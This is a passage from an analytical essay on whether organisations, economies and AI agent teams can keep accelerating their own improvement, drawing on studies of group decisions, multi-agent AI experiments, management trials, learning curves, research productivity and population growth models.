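Groups also fail to use knowledge that their members have. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate had more good qualities than the others. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read about only some of the best candidate's good qualities, although the four members together had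 the complete list. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, because they spent much of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew. A laboratory could fail in the same way if researchers in different departments each held some of the clues to a better design.

A prediction market gives people a reason to use what only they know. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company, where employees bet on matters such as sales and project deadlines. The market prices beat the companies' own expert forecasts, with a mean squared error up to 25 per cent lower. A 25 per cent reduction makes a typical error about 13 per cent smaller. Google's employees were too optimistic, but the markets became more accurate as traders gained experience.

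A firm can adopt a tool that makes it better at judging its own projects, and the tool can improve with use. This is an example of a firm improving its own thinking. But forecasts stop improving once they reflect everything the staff know, and staff can't learn how to design a project better from a more accurate forecast that it will be late.

### Whether the limit is human

People talk slowly, defend their own suggestions and miss emails. If these habits caused most of the problems in human groups, teams of AI agents should do well at every kind of task.

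Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers together. The second had a coordinator, the third had a debate among equals, and the fourth had both. Each team had the same total budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the single agent, so its members had to share that budget.

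| Task | One agent succeeds | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while a second follows the news and a third works out how a merger would affect operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

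In the planning tasks, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the building to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The members used up their budget on messages. Each message also leaves out some information, whereas a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory.

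AI teams therefore have much the same strengths and weaknesses as human ones, which suggests that the limit comes mostly from the tasks. Some of the damage was avoidable, though, because a sensible manager would have given the Minecraft task to one agent, and the group would then have done about as well as that agent. Delegating in this way keeps a group from doing much worse than a single agent, but it doesn't make the group superhuman at such work.

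The one clear advantage teams had over single agents was checking. The kinds of team in which members or a coordinator reviewed the work made 23 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams without review made slightly more. Shaw saw something similar in his groups of four.

In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of agents that debated as equals did best at a smaller size. The number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for teams that build applications, with the lowest token use per agent at around eight agents. Token use doesn't show whether the applications got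 better or worse.

The fixed budget makes the comparison useful, because self-sustaining acceleration also assumes fixed outside inputs. With a given stock of chips, splitting the work among more agents often gains nothing. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a company buys more chips and adds agents without taking compute from its existing ones.

The models date from 2025, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences in those rows are not meaningful. The most robust finding was that teams help less when a single agent already does well. The benefit tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. If that holds for stronger models, teams will be useful mainly on problems that are still hard for one agent, and research on better designers is presumably one of them. Kim and colleagues also suggest that models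 might one day exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. This could greatly reduce the overhead of coordination, but a step that needs the result of the previous one would still have to wait for it.

### What kind of work designing better designers is

Research on better designers includes work that can be divided and work that has to be done in order. In AI, researchers with enough chips can test a hundred changes to a training method at once, and programmers can write different parts of the software separately. But somebody has to work out why the tests came out as they did, and the results determine what to test next. The machines in Good's argument also have to be built one after another, because each one designs the next. A larger laboratory can shorten each round, but not below the time needed for the steps that depend on each other.

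Software repair is the task in the table closest to this research, and teams did no better at it than individuals. But correcting a known fault in an existing program is a much smaller job than finding a better way to train a model, so this result can't settle whether teams would outperform individuals at the research.

AI agents make possible a test that nobody could run on people. One agent would get 100 days to improve a method for training small models, and 100 copies of it would get one day, with the same total computing. If the copies got about as far, this kind of research could be split among many agents. If the single agent got much further, the research would depend on long chains of thought. A second test, comparing many weak agents with one strong agent at equal cost, would show whether having more agents can make up for each being less capable. Both tests should measure how well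 the resulting system does the next round of research.

If the copies kept up, large laboratories would probably already have the superiority that Good's argument needs, and something else, such as improvements getting harder to find, would have to explain why there has been no explosion so far. If the copies fell far behind, a laboratory with a thousand researchers would be a poor model of Good's machine. A machine thinking a thousand times faster than a person might then make progress that no organisation could match by hiring.

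## Whether an organisation can redesign how it improves

A laboratory that is good at designing machines may still be poor at redesigning itself. Like any firm, it can buy better tools, rewrite its routines, merge or split departments, hire different people and change what it rewards staff for. It can train them, but it can't change how their brains work.

Some of these changes do more than others to help with the next change. Better software helps the people who write or choose next year's software. Hiring cleverer people helps with later hiring, but only until the firm has the best people it can attract. A bonus for good ideas may bring in more ideas, but doubling the bonus probably won't double the number of ideas.

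Reorganising is harder still, because somebody has to judge which structure would work better. Arbital notes that no known method combines employees' judgement about strategy the way prediction markets combine their forecasts. A few executives usually decide, and the last reorganisation probably did little to improve their judgement.

### Routines that change routines

Winter (2003), in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities*, calls the skills a firm uses to earn its current income "zero-level" capabilities. A carmaker's ability to build its existing models is an example. Dynamic capabilities, such as developing new models, extend or change these skills, much as Engelbart's level B improves level A. Logically, a firm could also add a routine for improving product development, and another for improving that routine.

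Each extra level costs money, because people have to work on it year after year. Winter points out that a firm can instead rely on "ad hoc problem solving", dealing with each need for change as it arises. Suppose a firm overhauls its product development once every five years at a cost of $2 million. A permanent team costing $1 million a year would be two and a half times as expensive, so it would have to find much better changes to be worthwhile. Many firms may lack higher-level routines because the routines would cost more than they earned.

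The hierarchy of routines also has to end somewhere. A firm has no routine for changing its highest routine, so people have to think of a better one themselves. Yudkowsky's argument about the brain that nobody can edit applies most directly at this level.

Eisenhardt and Martin (2000), in *Dynamic capabilities*, argue that dynamic capabilities are much alike across effective firms and amount to "best practice". In markets that change only moderately, the capabilities rely heavily on existing knowledge. If so, a firm that adopts them may catch up with its best competitors but still be unable to discover anything better. It is also unlikely to get far ahead of those competitors, because they can develop similar practices in other ways.

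### An experiment in Indian weaving plants

Well-managed firms tend to be more productive, but that doesn't show that better management raises productivity. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does by giving free consulting to a randomly chosen group of large Indian textile firms. According to the follow-up, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), the trial covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton and had about 270 employees on average.

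The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. They spent a month studying each plant in the experiment and recommending changes. In the treated plants, they stayed for another four months to help managers make the changes.

Before the trial, 93 per cent of the treated plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them. A plant that learns to analyse its defects gains a routine for improving other routines, so the trial is a fair test of whether such routines lead to further improvement.

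Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had failed to adopt these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them.

The researchers went back in 2017, about seven years after the consulting ended. In the treated plants, the average share of the 38 practices in use rose from 25 per cent to 60 per cent during the trial, then fell to 46 per cent by 2017. In the control plants, which received only the month of study and advice, it rose from 28 per cent to 40 per cent, then fell to 32 per cent.

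Plants mostly kept the practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stocks, such as recording defects by type and maintaining machines before they broke down. They were much more likely to drop daily defect monitoring and the daily meetings to discuss defects, though they kept their daily meetings about production. So they often went on collecting defect data but stopped using it in a way that could have led to further changes.

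The most common reason treated plants dropped a practice was the arrival of a new plant manager. Practices also lapsed when the firm's directors had less time for the plant. The routines evidently depended on particular people.

Bloom and colleagues compared their results with what they call the "Toyota way", in which better systems for measuring and monitoring work start a continuous cycle of improvement. None of the treated plants showed this cycle. They all improved between 2008 and 2011 and then slipped back, though by less than the researchers and consultants had predicted.

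The score has a weakness as a test of recursion. It counts only the 38 practices on the original list, so a plant would get no credit for inventing a new one. However, the treated firms later adopted better marketing practices, which the consultants hadn't covered, and hired more consultants at their own expense.

Their productivity lead may also have kept growing. The number of looms per worker, which tends to rise when machines break down less, averaged about 27 per cent higher than in the control firms over the years after the trial, and was 51 per cent higher in 2017. But with so few firms, the researchers couldn't rule out that the lead had stayed the same throughout.

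Giorcelli studied Italian firms whose managers went on training trips to the United States in the 1950s. Those firms were 15 per cent more productive than similar firms after one year and 31 per cent more productive after ten. After the first year, their productivity therefore grew about 1.4 per cent a year faster than that of similar firms. Better management had a lasting effect, but if it had made the firms steadily better at improving, the yearly gains should have got larger over time.

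### Learning from experience

Firms also improve by making the same thing many times. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Engineers noticed this pattern, called a learning curve, in aircraft factories in the 1930s. If the hours of work needed fall by 20 per cent with each doubling and the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

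With a fixed staff, such a firm improves more and more slowly. Each doubling of cumulative output requires twice as many aircraft as the one before, and each aircraft takes 80 per cent as long to make, so the doubling takes 1.6 times as long. Successive doublings would take less time only if the time per aircraft fell by more than half with each doubling.

The growth equation gives the same result. If productivity is proportional to total past output raised to the power b, and staff and equipment are fixed, the growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/b. A 20 per cent learning curve has a b of about 0.32, which makes p about −1.1. With a 50 per cent curve, b and p both equal 1, so productivity grows exponentially.

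Firms often do better than this because their sales grow. If a firm's total output doubles every two years, its costs fall by 20 per cent every two years. But the firm then needs more customers, workers and machines, so the improvement isn't self-sustaining.

If a firm learnt to learn faster, its learning curve would steepen, with costs falling by, say, 20 per cent at one doubling of cumulative output, 22 per cent at the next and 25 per cent at the one after. In the usual curve, costs fall by the same percentage at every doubling, so wherever it fits well, the firm's percentage saving is no greater at the tenth doubling than at the first. Even a steepening curve would be ambiguous evidence, since the firm's suppliers might have started selling it better materials or machines.

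### Whether firms evolve

Natural selection improves organisms without anybody judging which changes are good. If competition did the same for firms, they might become better at improving themselves even if nobody inside them knew how.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition isn't enough. He uses Price's equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

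change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Fitness here means success at reproducing. If tall animals have more offspring than short ones, the next generation will be taller, but only to the extent that offspring inherit their parents' height.

DNA passes on characteristics very accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage can therefore last for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread, and other useful genes can build on it. Firms sometimes spin off new firms, but much of a firm's character comes from its senior staff, who can't be copied into the new firm.

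The share of an advantage that new firms inherit limits how much can build up over generations. If competition adds 3 points to firms' average performance in each generation, but new firms inherit only half of the accumulated advantage, the inherited advantage never exceeds 3 points. It levels off at 27 points if they inherit 90 per cent, and at 297 if they inherit 99 per cent.

Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy improves the average firm by removing incompetent ones. But he thinks people design nearly all the complicated features of a firm, and bankruptcy then removes some of the bad designs. His argument therefore leaves open whether firms can improve themselves by design, though it counts against the idea that markets will produce self-improving firms by accident.

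Selection also needs copies to differ, so franchises are not a counterexample. A fast-food chain gives each new restaurant the same recipes, equipment and training to make them identical. Yudkowsky similarly argues that tiny self-copying machines would hardly evolve if every copy were exact. If one restaurant finds a better way to fry potatoes, the rest of the chain will probably use it only if head office changes the manual, which is design rather than selection.

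Good ideas can also spread without any firm reproducing. One reader objected that other companies are likely to copy a company with a successful idea. Another replied that statistical methods of quality control had reached few American companies even by the late 1980s, though their advocates had promoted them since the 1930s.

The Indian trial partly supports both readers. Executives in the treated firms copied the new practices from one of their plants to another, and by 2017 the plants where the consultants had never worked scored as well as the plants where they had. Few practices spread between the firms in the study, although control firms picked up some from firms outside it. In an earlier version of *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) described modern management as a technology that spreads slowly between firms.

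Competition did little to speed this up. Only one of the 17 firms was closing down in 2017, and it had received the consultants' full help. Its owner had died, and the land was worth more as housing.

### How long companies last

If firms became better at improving themselves as they got older, we might expect older firms to disappear less often. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same at every age. About half the companies were gone after ten years, though estimates range from seven to twelve years depending on the method.

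Britain has a similar pattern. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that about half of larger listed companies survive any ten-year period, apart from the years just after the Second World War. Of 1,513 companies in 1948, only 19 were left in 2018.

But few of these "deaths" are failures. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths in their data, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8 per cent. In the British study, 83 per cent of deaths were takeovers. A buyer may want a company because it is badly run and easy to improve, or because it has excellent methods, so we can learn little from the death rate about which companies were improving. Takeovers also weaken the case for evolution by selection, since a company absorbed by a competitor may bring its practices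 with it.

Listed companies have usually survived their difficult first years. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, found that the failure rate of new American businesses generally falls over their first five years. The businesses may be learning, or the weakest may fail first and leave the stronger ones.

Studies disagree on whether larger companies last longer. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer, but *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1997) found that the chance of an American manufacturer leaving the market was nearly the same at every size.

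Survival is a poor measure of improvement. Eight of the 19 British survivors grew more slowly than the economy. If every firm's ability to improve rose equally, none would gain on the others, and the death rate could stay flat. The survival data show that age gives listed companies little protection, but not whether a company's rate of improvement is rising.

### How companies grow

The physicist Geoffrey West and his collaborators have studied how the properties of animals, cities and companies change with size. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues examined 31,553 listed American companies and found that net income rises roughly as the 0.85 power of assets. A company with ten times the assets of another therefore earns only about seven times as much.

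Companies' assets grow through income and borrowing. In the American data, liabilities rise in proportion to assets, so the growth equation applies, where A is assets and p is about 0.85. A company's percentage growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time its assets grow tenfold. Zhang and colleagues predict that the average company's assets will grow roughly as the sixth power of its age, which is fast at first but slower than exponential in the long run.

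They tested the theory on 3,160 Chinese companies, where the exponent for income was 0.83. The growth curve had a somewhat different shape there because larger Chinese companies owe more in proportion to their assets.

The American market as a whole still grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because new companies keep entering and old ones keep leaving. If they are right, an economy can keep growing at a steady percentage rate even though each company's growth slows down.

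An exponent below 1 is at most indirect evidence against self-sustaining acceleration in companies, because assets aren't the same as capability. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something may pass the savings on to customers and hardly grow. Another may take on debt and expand without improving. Zhang and colleagues also can't explain why the exponents have the values they do. Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal, since assets would grow as the fifth power of a company's age if it were 0.8 and as the tenth power if it were 0.9.

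Some companies depart from the curve, including Apple, which grew much faster. In the comments on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, one reader complained that West's laws had too many exceptions to be fundamental. Another replied that a statistical pattern doesn't have to fit every case. The second reader also thought that diminishing returns don't rule out exponential growth or breakthroughs, because they had set in long before the twentieth century and hadn't prevented its huge advances.

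Some groups seem to get more out of each member as they grow. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) reports that the output of open-source software projects rises roughly as the 4/3 power of the number of contributors. With twice as many contributors, a project produces about 2.5 times as much. The effect weakens in larger projects, and periods in which it occurs are much less common above 33 contributors. Busy projects may also attract more people, which would make the effect look stronger than it is. The contributors are an outside input, so this exponent isn't the p in the growth equation. The effect would produce a loop only if the extra output brought in still more contributors.

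### When a tool speeds up part of the work

Suppose a software company makes a programming tool and uses it to develop the next version. Each round of development takes 100 days, with 30 for coding and 70 for deciding what to build, running tests and finding out what users need.

A new version of the tool makes coding 20 per cent faster, which cuts the 30 days of coding to 25. The next round takes 95 days instead of 100, so it runs about 5 per cent faster. Even if the tool cut coding time to zero, the other 70 days would remain, so it can't make a round more than 100/70, or about 1.43, times as fast.

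If every version makes coding another 20 per cent faster, the tenth version cuts coding time to about 5 days and the whole round to 75. The eleventh then saves less than a day. The tool helps to improve itself in every round, but each improvement leaves less coding time to save.

The ceiling rises when the tool helps with more of the work:

| Share of the work the tool speeds up | Gain in speed when that share gets 20% faster | Greatest possible speed |
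|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 9% | 2 times |
| 80% | 15% | 5 times |
| 90% | 18% | 10 times |
| 99% | 20% | 100 times |
| 100% | 20% | No ceiling from this cause |

Increasing the tool's share of the work from 30 to 50 per cent raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 1.43 to 2. An increase from 90 to 99 per cent raises it from 10 to 100, although it adds less than half as much work to the tool's share. Once coding is quick, the company therefore gains most in the long run by extending the tool to new tasks, such as testing, and little by making it even better at coding. The last few tasks raise the ceiling most, and they may well be the hardest to automate.

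The calculation assumes that the company does the same work faster. If coding takes less time, the company can do more of it, perhaps by building five versions of a feature and keeping the one users like best. Each round might then improve the tool more, even if it took almost as long as before. The calculation also assumes that the tasks happen one after another. If the company already codes and tests at the same time, and testing takes longer, faster coding may not shorten the round.

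If the tool can't do some fixed share of the work, faster rounds alone can raise the company's rate of improvement only by a limited factor. This is like k in the growth equation rising and then levelling off. For improvement to keep accelerating, the tool would have to keep taking over the remaining work or produce larger gains in each round.

### What would show that the rate was rising

A firm that says it is getting better at improving needs a measure that is comparable from year to year, such as the hours of work needed to make a product of fixed quality. Its yearly percentage gain on that measure would have to keep rising for many years, as in the example of Engelbart's level C.

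The gains would also have to come from the firm's own changes, so researchers would have to subtract the effect of any extra staff, equipment or computing power. A control group of similar firms would help, since they buy from the same suppliers and read the same business books. In a trial like the Indian one, the treated firms' lead would have to widen by a larger percentage each year after the consultants left.

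A large firm could run a more direct experiment on itself by randomly assigning some teams its current methods for finding and testing improvements, and others the methods it used five years ago. Both groups would start with the same production process, number of people and budget. After a year, the firm would compare how much each group had improved the process. If the current methods led to more improvement, and repeating the experiment every five years showed a similar advantage for the newest methods, the firm would be getting steadily better at improving.

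The firm would also need to know where the winning methods came from, because methods bought from consultants or copied from competitors wouldn't show that it improves itself. Even methods the firm invented itself might not make its productivity grow faster outside the experiment. Both groups in the experiment work on the same process, but over time a firm makes the easy improvements first, and better methods may only offset the growing difficulty of the rest.

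## Whether improvements get harder to find

Firms, industries and economies make the easy improvements first. Economists have tried to measure how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find, mostly by comparing a technology's rate of improvement with the number of people working on it.

### Jones's equation

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

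dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is normally at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68 per cent more progress, because some of them repeat each other's work or need time to coordinate.

The exponent β measures how much scarcer ideas become as technology advances. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, a technology that is twice as advanced improves at half the percentage rate.

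With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. It is below 1 whenever β is above zero, so percentage growth slows. Growth stays steady only if the workforce expands fast enough to make up for the scarcity of ideas, which requires

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

If λ is 1 and β is 3, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4.5 per cent a year produces technology that grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology growth gradually fades.

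In this equation, percentage growth can keep speeding up without outside help only if better technology also enlarges or improves the research workforce.

### How technology can enlarge its own workforce

Better technology can support more people, some of whom will have new ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines this with the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population size. In this model, better farming leads to more people rather than richer people, and the larger population then improves farming faster.

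AI offers a more direct way. Suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Substituting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec took the same step decades ago in models of AI speeding up progress in computer hardware.

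With computing power fixed, the exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. The same algebra applies to Kremer's loop if population rises in proportion to technology.

The table compares two technologies that both start at a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, with λ at 0.8.

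| Scarcity of ideas | Research workforce | Growth exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | Fixed | 0.6 | 8.0 years | 10.5 years | 13.9 years |
| β = 0.4 | Grows with technology | 1.4 | 6.1 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| β = 1.2 | Fixed | −0.2 | 10.8 years | 24.8 years | 57.1 years |
| β = 1.2 | Grows with technology | 0.6 | 8.0 years | 10.5 years | 13.9 years |

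The growing workforce raises the exponent by 0.8 for both technologies, but only the one with the lower β accelerates. The other improves much faster than it would with a fixed workforce, though each doubling takes longer than the last.

Ord calls the accelerating case a "labour explosion" because the system gains more researchers, not cleverer ones. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. This assumes the artificial researchers can do every part of the job.

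### What steady progress has cost

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't look like more research. If β were zero and λ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

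The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown by about 35 per cent a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) finds that keeping up this pace in 2014 took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's research give factors between 8 and 26.

Crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed increased 23-fold, but corn yields grew more slowly than before, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. It fell by a factor of 19 for soybeans, 12 for wheat and 4 for cotton. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the declines smaller for corn, soybeans and wheat, and research productivity for cotton then rises slightly.

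Pharmaceutical companies increased their research effort ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Between 1970 and 2007, drugs approved per unit of research fell by a factor of 11, then recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level. Bloom and colleagues judge research on cancer and heart disease by the fall in mortality. By that measure, its productivity declined by roughly 5 per cent a year.

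The whole American economy shows the same pattern. Research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. So new industries apparently haven't made up for falling returns in old ones.

If λ is 1, dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the technology's yearly growth rate gives a rough value for β. Research productivity falls at similar yearly rates for chips and crops, but the implied values of β are very different.

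| Technology | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in research productivity | Rough β | Exponent with fixed workforce | Exponent if workforce grew with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Crop yields, seed research only | 1.5% | about 6% | 4 | −3 | −2 |
| Crop yields, with crop protection | 1.5% | about 4% | 2.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

Chips are the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but the difficulty has risen slowly compared with the progress. Each doubling of chip density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 14 per cent. In contrast, doubling a crop's yield makes the next percentage gain about 16 times harder on the narrow count, and between six and seven times harder on the broad one.

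Nobody knows the true value of λ, and Bloom and colleagues also report results with λ at 0.75. A lower λ reduces the estimate of β roughly in proportion, so it hardly affects whether λ or β is greater. On these figures, r is about 5 for chips and well below 1 for crops.

An r of 5 suggests that progress can keep accelerating on its own even as research productivity falls, if the technology can do the research on itself. It doesn't mean that the chip industry was close to an explosion, because denser chips gave engineers better design software but didn't increase the number of engineers. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as the cost of factories, holds progress back.

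Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Progress per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 if it is measured by transistors added to each chip. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the relevant question for recursive self-improvement, because self-sustaining acceleration requires a rising percentage rate.

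### Are ideas the problem?

Research productivity in this sense combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to economic growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) study the steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They use patents to measure ideas, and their data cover all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

One study finds that patents per dollar of research have risen, after adjusting for inflation. The same is true of patents that later inventors cite and of breakthrough patents. The fall in patents per unit of research that worried earlier economists appears only among publicly listed firms, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

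A firm's extra research also seems to bring in more patents than it used to. In the 1970s, a 1 per cent increase in a firm's research spending went with about 0.26 per cent more patents, compared with 0.48 per cent by the 2010s. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its spending would get only about 40 per cent more patents.

The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker hasn't weakened, but the growth in sales per worker that patents don't explain has declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure among the other things that affect growth.

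Patents are an imperfect measure because they leave out many ideas, and those may be the ideas that have become scarce. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat every fall in research productivity as evidence of a general law that ideas get harder to find. The economy-wide β may partly reflect problems with spreading and using inventions, in which case research could speed up without the economy doing so.

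Some of the difficulty may also come from the researchers. Fort and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors are older when they first patent and work in bigger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they reach the frontier. If AI systems did the research, this part of β might shrink, because they can copy what earlier systems know, but the part that comes from the problems themselves would remain. We can't separate the two using Bloom and colleagues' figures, which cover only research done by people.

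### A loop that ran for most of history

Kremer's loop has by far the longest record, with population estimates going back to one million BC. His model predicts that, over most of history, the percentage growth rate of population was proportional to its size, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 2. His tests on those estimates support this prediction.

He also compares societies that had no contact with each other. Those with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the loop than a single world trend, which might have many causes. But fertile land could have given a society both a large initial population and better prospects for technology.

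Kremer's result is hard to reconcile with the modern figures. If population rises in proportion to technology, an exponent of 2 requires λ − β = 1, which leaves no room for scarcer ideas or duplicated effort. Perhaps writing, trade and schools kept making people more inventive, which would have raised δ and hidden the growing scarcity of ideas. Bloom and colleagues note that Kremer also considered a λ above 1, because people in larger networks may help each other more than they duplicate each other's work.

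The record is also less regular than the rule implies. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) lists the population estimates that Kremer used, from which one can calculate the growth rates.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% |
| 1000 to 500 BC | 50 million | 0.14% |
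| AD 200 to 400 | 190 million | 0 |
| AD 800 to 1000 | 220 million | 0.09% |
| AD 1000 to 1100 | 265 million | 0.19% |

Population growth clearly sped up over the whole period. But by Kremer's rule, it should have been nearly four times as fast in AD 200 as in 1000 BC, and instead the population didn't grow at all for the next two centuries.

The ancient numbers are informed guesses from few independent sources. Hanson (2000) says that Kremer relied on one set of population estimates back to 10,000 BC and on only three estimates for earlier periods. Figures for ancient economic output are weaker still. The economist Brad De Long inferred many of them from population growth, using a relationship that seems to hold for the low incomes of roughly 1850 to 1950. So ancient output seems to accelerate along with population partly because De Long calculated many of the output figures from population.

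### Infinity in November 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot extended the curve into the future in *Doomsday*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted the curve to 24 population estimates and got an exponent of about 2, like Kremer's.

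According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, the calculation assumed that people would avoid a large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, cooperate worldwide and find ways to produce unlimited food.

With an exponent of 2, the yearly growth rate equals 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. That gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and about 5 per cent in 2006. Actual population growth peaked at around 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

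The population itself took longer to fall behind the curve, because it had been above the curve when growth began to slow. Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987, and Willms says the population was still ahead in 1994. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the fall below the curve to around 2000. In October 2026, a month before the date, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

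The date of the singularity was never very certain, even if the general shape of the curve was right. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a slightly different curve, with the singularity around 2100, also fits the population data reasonably well.

Population growth stopped rising with output because people had smaller families as they grew richer and more of their children survived. Technology kept improving, but it increasingly raised incomes instead of the number of potential inventors. Countries could still increase research by moving a larger share of workers into it, but that share can't exceed 100 per cent.

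In 2020 David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modelled world economic output over the past 12,000 years. His model includes random shocks and so gives a range of futures, but its output too tends towards infinity around the middle of this century. The model relies on weak ancient data, and it doesn't closely match recent decades, as world output has grown by a few per cent a year since the 1960s without speeding up.

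Kremer's loop is broken because more output no longer leads to more inventors. AI could restore that link, because a company can turn money into artificial researchers by buying chips, without waiting for anybody to have children. The old acceleration might then resume. But the inventors in Kremer's evidence were people, so we can't tell from it how useful artificial ones would be.

### Cities that grow faster as they get bigger

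Cities show a milder form of increasing returns. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that wages, patents and economic output in a city rise faster than its population, typically in proportion to population raised to the power of 1.1 to 1.3. A company's income, by contrast, rises more slowly than its assets.

They then built a growth equation in which a city uses its output to maintain its existing population and add more people. If output rises faster than population, the equation has a finite-time singularity. In practice the city would run short of some resource first, and then stagnate or collapse unless a major innovation reset the process. Each reset starts from a larger city, so the next one has to come sooner. With an exponent of 1.15, a city that is ten times as large has only about 70 per cent as long before the next crisis.

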